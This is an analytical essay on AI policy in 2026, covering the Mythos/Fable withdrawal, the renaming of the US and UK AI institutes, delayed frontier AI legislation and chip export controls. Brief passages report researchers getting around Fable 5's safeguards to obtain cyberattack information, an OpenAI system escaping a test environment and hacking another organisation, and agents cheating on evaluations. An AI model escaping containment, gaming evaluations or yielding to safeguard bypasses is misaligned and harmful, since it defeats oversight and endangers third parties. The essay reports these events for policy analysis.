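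The most likely reason for the order is Mythos, a family of Anthropic models that the company had described as too good at hacking to release to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the damage such hacking could do to the financial system. That would explain why an order on AI models names the Treasury first among the agencies in charge and deals almost entirely with hacking. This is an inference from the order's contents, which don't mention Mythos.

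### The Fable incident

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, his government forced a frontier model off the market. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it safe for public use. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards to get information useful in a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' frontier models worried him too.

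On June 12 the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Nolan, relying partly on unnamed people close to the companies, reports that the deadline was 90 minutes. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. US export rules can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic took the directive as amounting to a ban and withdrew both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

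Anthropic called the action disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The company had been fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract for months, which gave reason to suspect motives other than safety. By July 1, less than three weeks after the shutdown order, the White House had cleared both models following a review of their hacking abilities (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

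The incident can't have caused Order 14409, which came ten days before the ban. The ban also didn't contradict the order's wording, which says only that the order's own section on frontier models creates no licensing power. Commerce used a different power that it already had. The incident could have influenced the voluntary framework that officials were drafting that summer, but there is no public evidence that it did. In July the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance and future policy. After seeing a rival lose its best product in an afternoon, other developers may have good reason to show the government their next models early, even if the law doesn't require it.

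### A secret framework and a public pact

The framework was due on August 1. On August 3, an official told reporters it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day.

Five weeks later the White House framework was still unpublished. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organizations asked Trump to release it. The signers ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some of the framework might need to stay secret, but objected that showing it only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and invites those companies to shape it for their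 own benefit. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write rules for frontier models without knowing what the existing rules were.

Secrecy also makes safeguards harder to protect from reversal. When a president revokes an executive order, the Federal Register publishes the revocation, but if an administration quietly shortens a test in an unpublished framework, or stops running it, outsiders may never find out. People can hardly defend a safeguard against the next government if they don't know what the safeguard consists of.

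On September 29, Trump released a voluntary safety accord at a White House meeting with technology executives. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He had also told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes a pact without penalties, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal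 force.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

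Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December the White House was in effect requiring approval before release. Six months earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming that kind of requirement.

### Elections or events?

This record can be read as proof of the objection, since the revocation of Order 14110 is a very clear example of an election undoing an AI safeguard. A party campaigned against the order, won, and revoked it within hours, without any finding that it had failed. The order would very probably have survived January 2025 if the Democrats had kept the White House.

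On the other reading, events shape policy more than elections do. Trump revoked Biden's order but returned to pre-release testing 16 months later, apparently because a model appeared that could endanger banks. He then went further than Biden had by taking a model off the market. The argument is that if a government this hostile to regulation ends up testing frontier models, any government will do so once the danger is clear enough.

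The second reading explains the direction of policy since the spring of 2026 better than the first, but it has two weaknesses. The return to testing was partial, because what came back in June was voluntary, secret and limited to hacking. It also came late, after more than 16 months in which no presidential order required frontier developers to report anything about their models. In that time the models' abilities grew to the point where Anthropic would not release its best one to the public. The country was lucky that the event that prompted the return, Mythos, was only a warning, and that it came from a company that chose to disclose what its model could do. A return prompted by a disaster would come too late to prevent it.

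The harm from this gap is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed the danger without any federal duty to do so, so Order 14110 might have added little in that case. The order would have helped most with a developer that preferred to keep quiet, and nobody knows what such a developer might have left unreported. A Democratic president would presumably have kept the reporting duty in force until Mythos appeared, but might also have left the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and relied on the companies' own test results.

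The two readings are therefore compatible. The election determined what protection was in place when the warning came, and the government then acted in response to it. The election had a large legal effect but perhaps a modest practical one, mainly because Order 14110 had called only for information from developers.

Presidential policy looks unsteady on either reading. Between June and December 2026, under one president, the White House disclaimed licensing, forced two models offline, restored them, wrote a secret framework, signed a voluntary pact and moved toward requiring approval. A developer planning a model in May could not have predicted the rules it would face in December. The firmest action in those months, the Fable ban, relied on export-control powers that Congress had enacted years before. Trump didn't need a new order to use them, and the next president will have them too.

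## What changed when the AI safety institutes were renamed?

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test frontier models, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names. Each institute survived an election that changed the governing party. The UK institute kept its funding and its access to models, and continued to publish. The US institute also kept testing, but in 2026 it went through two directors in about three months, and the White House told it to stop publishing its results.

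### Three names for the US institute

The Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement. Under its first name, the institute said it aimed to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. NIST announcements from that period describe draft guidance for developers, tests run with the UK institute before models were released, and the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024.

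The U.S. institute was renamed on June 3, 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". A year later, however, The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* argued that the change was more than cosmetic because dropping "safety" signalled a preference for light rules.

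After Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence", the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This probably happened around the end of September 2026, since NIST edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, on September 30.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the institute's current mission. The institute is to be industry's main contact in government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also to check foreign models for hidden back doors and oppose burdensome foreign regulation. The mission changed little with the third name. NIST described the institute's opposition to foreign regulation and its work with other agencies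 in the same words under the second name, except that "AI" has become "SI".

The mission changed with the second name, from helping developers reduce risk to serving national security, competition with China and the interests of American industry. The list of duties doesn't mention models that escape human control. The words "such as" leave room for that risk, and the institute has published a blog post on AI agents that cheat on their evaluations. But an official who wanted to keep the institute away from the subject could argue that loss of control isn't "demonstrable". That argument has become harder to make since July 2026, when, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and hacked another organization.

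Testing continued after the renaming. The renamed institute evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and NIST lists an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name and kept working. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes a list of evaluation practices that the network's members agree on.

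### April to July 2026

In April 2026, ten months after the first renaming, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute. He lasted four days, and Chris Fall took over. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account that it decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and training. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened to remove him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

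On May 5 the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government examine models before and after release, including in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force on updated terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed, so five developers now had agreements with the institute.

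Within a week, the announcement was gone from the department's website. Officials told the institute's staff to take it down but didn't explain why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Gold's sources later said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with Order 14409, the executive order Trump was about to sign. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* pointed out that removing a page doesn't necessarily cancel a program, and there is no sign that the agreements lapsed.

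On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the institute already did. Gold adds that the White House told the institute to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies.

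Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network can help attackers, and a developer who knows what is in a test can train a model to pass it. But these are reasons to withhold parts of a report, and the instruction covered entire reports. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help outside researchers and had served as a warning to American businesses about insecure Chinese models.

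The halt was only partial. In July the institute published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), which covered a Chinese model that was probably the most capable with freely downloadable weights when it came out. Six days later, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint study of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). The study included the American models only for comparison, although they were more dangerous than Kimi K3 in this test.

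Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In an August letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna complained that the institute no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in those models. Trump's own action plan had required that work. By November, the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The institute's web page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as news.

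Fall left on July 20, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed he had resigned, and that an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another cites reports that the White House had ousted him. The evidence that Fall was ousted is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

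### Closer to the White House

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in *The Information*, the administration planned in October to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On November 8 the Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that two former officials said the institute's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

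Some people think this could help the institute by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. It lacked influence where it was. Transformer found that the institute was only peripherally involved when the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Its staff seem to have tested Fable days before the ban, but the decision came out of a contest among cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the institute, so physical and political closeness to decision-makers may be the best available substitute.

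The UK gives this argument some support, since its institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. But the UK institute publishes its work, so other people can find out if a minister ignores a published warning. When the US institute's findings stay inside the White House, nobody outside can tell whether officials softened or suppressed a result to please a company. The critics whom the Associated Press interviewed worried about this kind of political influence over the findings.

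Moving the institute would also expose it more to elections. A new president replaces most of the White House's senior staff, while specialists at NIST usually stay. The institute would gain influence with this president, but the move would somewhat weaken its prospects under the next one.

There is already some evidence on how closeness works out. Reuters reported that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months before October, or around April. The deleted announcement, the halt to publication and Fall's departure all followed within months. The institute's regular budget was still $10 million in November. The first half-year of this informal arrangement was discouraging, though a formal move might have brought more.

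Part of the struggle is over which agency should do the testing. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Gold found that some officials favored moving the testing to the NSA, while others replied that only the institute had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. If the NSA took over, the government might well test models more thoroughly, but the public would learn less about the results.

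### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the election of July 2024. Labour renamed the institute in 2025, dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, and added a team on criminal uses of AI, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

Most of the British institute's original safety work continued after the renaming. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that the renamed institute offered £5 million in research grants, and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, named human oversight of autonomous systems among the aims. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment and control among its research areas, and it also studied whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. Its alignment research program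 was attracting new corporate partners a year after the name changed, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) from DSIT, the ministry that houses the institute. The renaming was a loss for people mainly worried about discriminatory algorithms, but it changed very little for those mainly worried about losing control of AI.

The UK institute is also far bigger. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while the US institute has about 30 staff in total. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. Transformer's figure is lower because it includes a $10 million loan that the US institute is spending over two years, which raises its funds for 2026 from $10 million to about $15 million.

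The difference in size seems to show in the results. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. The documents listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US institute. This doesn't prove that the US institute's tests failed, since it may have found problems that remained classified, but the public record of testing America's best models comes largely from a foreign government.

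By other measures, the British institute isn't especially secure. No act of Parliament establishes it, it has no power to regulate, and a minister could close it or change its mission without new legislation. It has had only an interim director, Adam Beaumont, since September 2025. He came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but the institute was still publishing test results in July 2026, when it analysed how far freely downloadable models lagged behind the best closed ones at hacking.

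### A new name or unstable leadership?

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | £66 million |
| Leadership | One director removed after four days and another gone after three months; an acting head since July 2026 | An interim director since September 2025 |
| Publication | Ordered to pause in June 2026; two assessments of Chinese models followed in July | Continuing |
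| Scope | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models | Hacking and other misuse, plus alignment, control and autonomy |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers, including access before release | Voluntary access to leading models before release |

The new names did less harm than the unstable leadership, and most of the damage came before the US institute got its third name. In the 11 months after the first renaming, the US institute increased the number of developers it had agreements with from two to five, and it continued to publish. Christiano, its best-known safety expert, was still there in July 2026, according to Transformer. The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name and continued nearly all of its work.

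The renaming may have done less visible harm by discouraging long studies of how models might escape control. Staff have less reason to start such studies when their mission is built around national security. But with about 30 people and a small budget, the institute would have struggled to do much of that research under any name.

Unstable leadership does more visible harm. Many of the people qualified to run such an institute have worked at a frontier developer, and Burns's removal showed them that a former employer could end their government career in a week. By the end of August, Gold was describing Christiano as a former adviser to the institute. His reason for leaving isn't public and may be unrelated to the leadership turnover, but an institute this small can't easily replace him.

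Fall was director when the order to stop publishing came, so a vacancy didn't cause the halt. White House officials could silence the institute because no statute sets out its duties or gives it a right to publish, and a director with ten years' experience would have faced the same order. This lack of legal protection probably also explains much of the turnover, because officials outside the institute could redirect it whenever they liked and disagreed about what it was for.

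The timing fits poorly with the objection about elections. Trump's victory in 2024 led to a new name and a narrower mission for the institute, but it remained productive for more than a year after he took office. His administration took away its public voice midway through his term, only a month after signing three new testing agreements.

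## Why has promised frontier AI legislation been delayed so often?

The White House could silence the US institute in 2026 partly because no statute protected it, although members of Congress had been trying to pass one for two years. In July 2024, Britain's government promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it still hasn't introduced one. Canada's bill stalled in a parliamentary committee and died in January 2025. A law that never passes leaves the same gap as one that a new government repeals, but elections explain only some of these delays.

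### The United States

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Senators from both parties introduce a bill to give the US institute a legal basis |
| September 2024 | By now, committees in both chambers have approved versions of the idea |
| January 2025 | The Congress ends without a floor vote, and the bills die |
| June 4, 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a draft Great American AI Act |
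| June 25, 2026 | The House Science Committee approves a new bill on the institute |
| July 23, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win both chambers |
| November 2026 | Trahan revises her proposals, adding an Office of AI Security |
| January 2027 | The new Congress meets, and any bill still unpassed has to start again |

The bills on the institute are the most puzzling failure, because hardly anyone opposed them openly. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass one by the end of the year. The committee vote in June 2026 was unanimous. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million,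 but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the institute needed. The delay is probably due more to low priority than to hostility, since congressional leaders have little floor time and can easily postpone a bill for a small office, even one with supporters in both parties.

The Great American AI Act draft covered much more. Its 269 pages combined the institute's legal basis with safety duties for developers, workforce programs and a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, meaning that federal law would displace them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Safety groups objected too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calling preemption a "generational mistake",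 while the industry group NetChoice complained about "aggressive" audits.

The draft also contained sunset clauses, which end parts of a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. The institute's powers and the developers' main duties would have ended three years after enactment. If Trump had signed the draft in late 2026, those parts would have expired in late 2029, during the next president's first year. Opponents could have ended them by blocking a renewal, without needing the votes for a repeal.

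The FRONTIER Act took the safety provisions out of the larger package and narrowed the preemption to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
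- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate.

The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary judgment or 90 days on a written finding, and the secretary could renew the longer order only with a fresh finding. This would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the suspension. Under such a law, Commerce might have had to defend the Fable ban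 at a hearing instead of simply imposing export controls.

Two details would make the Act less durable. It lets a new Commerce official raise the computing threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, so only Congress could correct a threshold that became too high. The Act also gives that official 180 days to write the main rules, whereas the median federal rulemaking takes 13 months. If Trump signed the Act in July 2027 and the rules took the usual time, they would appear in August 2028, and the next Congress will probably be able to cancel rules issued from about then onward.

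The escape of an OpenAI system in July 2026, which ended in a break-in at the company Hugging Face, made legislation more urgent but didn't produce agreement. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. On September 16, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

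The leaders were unwilling to legislate. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could police themselves and that Trump dismissed the danger as a "hoax". The bills' supporters also disagreed about which part of the government should be in charge. Trahan and Obernolte chose the Commerce Department, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run the tests, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on another bill, which he hadn't released.

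### After the midterms

The midterms removed one obstacle, the Republican leadership of both chambers. Early counts pointed to as many as 56 Democrats in the Senate and 261 in the House (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, if everyone voted. A new House caucus on AI safety had seven Republicans among its 26 founding members (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). That is notable given the White House's position, but far fewer than the 29 needed to override a veto.

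Trump's position is unclear. Free Press Journal's *'I'll Veto Them'* (2026) reports that he promised to veto anything "insane" but also said that he and the Democrats would "probably work something out". A bill requiring outside audits and approval before release wouldn't be far from his administration's own practice by December. But he had repeatedly rejected writing mandatory rules into law, and a president who can impose and drop requirements at will has a reason to prefer that power to a statute.

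Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto makes a light-touch law the realistic option. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, mentions a third route, inserting AI rules into the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. That would make the rules harder to veto. The Democrats' plans already include independent testing and clearer liability for harm. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in early 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until the second half of 2028 because of its 18-month delay.

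### The United Kingdom

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The party then won a majority of more than 170 seats, and no general election is due until 2029. A British government with such a majority can pass almost any law it wants, so the delays were Labour's choice.

| Date | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech, which announces the government's program, promises to seek a law but names no AI bill | None in the speech |
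| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, says legislation will come within the next year | |
| February 2025 | A bill planned for before Christmas slips to the summer at the earliest | Alignment with the new Trump administration |
| June 2025 | Kyle's bill slips by at least another year | He wants a broader bill that also covers copyright |
| September 2025 | Liz Kendall replaces Kyle, with no bill published | Cabinet reshuffle |
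| October 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, says he won't legislate for its own sake | Existing law and a lack of data centers already prevent the building of superintelligence in Britain |
| December 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejects a law to slow frontier AI | Britain could lose access to the best foreign models |

The reason for the February 2025 delay came from Labour sources who spoke to the *Guardian*, not from an official announcement. The sources had also worried that a bill would deter AI companies. The reason in June was a real dispute between the government and musicians, writers and film-makers over whether developers could train models on their work without permission. Kyle's decision to cover both AI safety and copyright in one bill tied safety to the harder issue.

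Narayan's argument is weaker. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a technology lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even a complete ban on building frontier models in Britain would not apply to the American and Chinese models that British people use.

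Four days after that report, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. He promised a specialist team to respond to incidents involving AI agents and proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The government tabled an amendment on October 19. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation and secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, would follow. Britain may therefore get some of the promised powers through a cyber security law, but nobody has set a date for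 them.

On November 18 a cross-party committee of MPs concluded that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee wants a law because the UK institute depends on voluntary access, and Reynolds fears one for the same reason. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes him saying that losing access to frontier models "would be counterproductive". His fear applies more to a law that slows development than to one that requires developers to report accidents.

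### Canada

Canada started earliest, in June 2022, when François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister in Justin Trudeau's Liberal government, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27, that would also have rewritten privacy law. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics disliked this, and they also disliked the plan to put a commissioner inside Champagne's own ministry, which was responsible for promoting the industry.

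Canada's government introduced Bill C-27, which included its proposed AI law, five months before ChatGPT came out. In late 2023, with the bill already in committee, Industry Minister François-Philippe Champagne proposed extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems, which the original had not mentioned. The committee began voting on the bill clause by clause in 2024 and got stuck on the privacy provisions, which came before the AI provisions.

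On January 6, 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill. His successor, Mark Carney, called an election before Parliament met again and won it in April. The Liberals were still in power and could have reintroduced the Act. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June that the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the old bill would not come back whole. He added that the United States and China did not want constraints. By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced a replacement.

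### Which delays came from elections?

| Cause | Where it mattered | Due to elections? |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral calendar | Ended the 2024 US bills and helped to end Canada's Act | Yes |
| Changes of minister | Britain and Canada | Mostly no, since the governing party stayed the same |
| Preemption | United States | No |
| Industry pressure | All three, though companies supported the US institute | Partly, through campaign spending |
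| Foreign pressure | Britain and Canada | Indirectly, through the US election of 2024 |
| Uncertainty about what to require | All three | No |

Most of the bills that died because of the electoral calendar were already in trouble. Canada's Act had spent two and a half years in Parliament before prorogation, and the American bills of 2024 had been out of committee for months. A deadline is more likely to kill a bill that its supporters have neglected than one they are determined to pass. If Congress had cared more about the institute, it could have revived the institute's bill in January 2025 with little extra work.

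Ministers have also changed while the same party stayed in power. Since promising legislation, Britain's Labour government has had a new technology secretary and a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Trudeau's resignation is harder to classify, because his own party pushed him out when polls suggested he would lose the coming election.

Britain offers the best test of the objection about elections. Its government had a secure majority and no election due soon, yet it had not passed its promised law by 2025, so those conditions are not enough to keep a government steady. The US election is the only one that clearly delayed the British bill. When a country depends on foreign models, political changes abroad can alter its policy even if its own voters have not changed their government.

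Elections also created some of the pressure to legislate. Labour made its promise during a campaign, and the midterms made an American law more likely. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes in November, and Free Press Journal cites Fox News' finding that voters blamed Republicans for the Iran war and tariffs. So the prospects of an AI safety law may have improved for reasons that had little to do with AI, and could worsen for similar reasons.

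### Did waiting avoid bad law?

There is a respectable case for the delays. If Canada had passed its Act as written in 2022, it would have had a law designed before general-purpose chatbots became popular. In the United States, a law based on 2023 ideas might have relied on companies' own tests before release and missed what a model does inside the company that built it. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. Subramanyam's language on containment came only after a model had escaped.

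Congress could also learn from the states. DLA Piper notes that the June draft borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York and a similar bill in Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. These outcomes helped show which rules could pass, though they are weaker evidence about which rules work.

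Some of the uncertainty about what a law should require is real. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but nobody can reliably measure either. The first gap on the British committee's list was the lack of a definition of acceptable risk. A legislature that wrote a precise standard now could easily get it wrong and then struggle to change it.

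The case for waiting is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but most of what legislatures postponed was simpler. Congress didn't need to know how to make a model safe before giving the institute a budget, a right to publish and a director whom White House aides couldn't remove in four days. Britain could have required developers to report serious incidents without settling its argument about copyright. Such measures would have produced much of the evidence needed for better rules, so postponing them prolonged the uncertainty. The ministers' own explanations also give little support to the case for waiting, since they cited Washington, copyright and access to foreign models far more often than any plan to learn something first.

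## Have US controls on AI chip exports been any steadier?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but it passed one on export controls in 2018. Joe Biden used that law in October 2022 to restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, and Donald Trump still restricts them. The law and the general aim have outlasted a change of president, which is why people often cite the chip controls as the AI policy that lasted. But the rules on what China may buy have kept changing, mostly under a single president.

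The controls limit who can get the computing power to train and run powerful models, but they don't make any model safer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the official reasons, including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks.

### How a license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods and require a license to export them, a system run by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Before shipping a chip, the seller checks whether it is on the list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. BIS also keeps an "entity list" of foreign companies, and sellers need a license to supply them even with goods that others can buy freely. The rules cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so they apply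 to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes most of them.

If a sale needs a license, BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant one. They reject nearly every application under a "presumption of denial" and weigh each one under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The more powerful H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

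### Biden's rules

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that both had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia therefore slowed the data links on its A100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower chip in China as the A800.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. It dropped the data-link test and covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimeter. It also required licenses for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below the 2,400 threshold for chips of its density.

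Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to fall just outside the rules, so the government had to act again each time, taking about 12 months for the A800 and 18 for the H20. If BIS had left the 2022 rules unchanged, they would gradually have become irrelevant, so a steady policy on chips needs frequent updates.

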